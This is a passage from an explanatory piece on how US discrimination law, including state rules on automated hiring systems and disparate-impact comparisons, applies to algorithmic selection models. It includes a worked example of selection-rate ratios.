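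State and local agencies can also enforce their own laws, some broader than Title VII. California's rules on automated decision systems in employment, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to these systems and make a company's testing for bias relevant evidence in a lawsuit. New York City employers must still publish their impact ratios. A national employer may therefore have to calculate a ratio for one government while another treats acting on that ratio as suspect. Under either government's rules, the employer can more easily defend measuring results and recording why it chose a model than changing individual outcomes.

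The Supreme Court is also due to decide a case about public schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. It concerns intentional discrimination, not disparate impact, but it raises the question of which comparison of rates shows that a policy harmed a group. The same question came up when Fairfax County, Virginia, changed its admissions criteria for a selective high school, and the Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. An appeals court found no adverse effect on Asian American applicants, because they still succeeded more often than others. The challengers thought the proper comparison was with results under the old policy. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear that case, and Justice Alito dissented. The Office of Legal Counsel cites his dissent to support its view of neutral policies.

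Suppose a selective programme admits 30% of group A and 15% of group B, then adopts new criteria that admit 24% and 20%. The min-ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and group A's admission rate falls by a fifth. On the appeals court's reasoning, A has suffered no adverse effect because its rate is still higher than B's. Developers create the same pattern whenever they replace a model with one that has a higher ratio and a lower rate for the best-off group. If the Supreme Court compares the new policy with the old one, members of that group will find it easier to show harm, although they would still have to prove that the developer acted because of race. If it compares the groups with each other, the group would have to fall behind another before its members could show harm.
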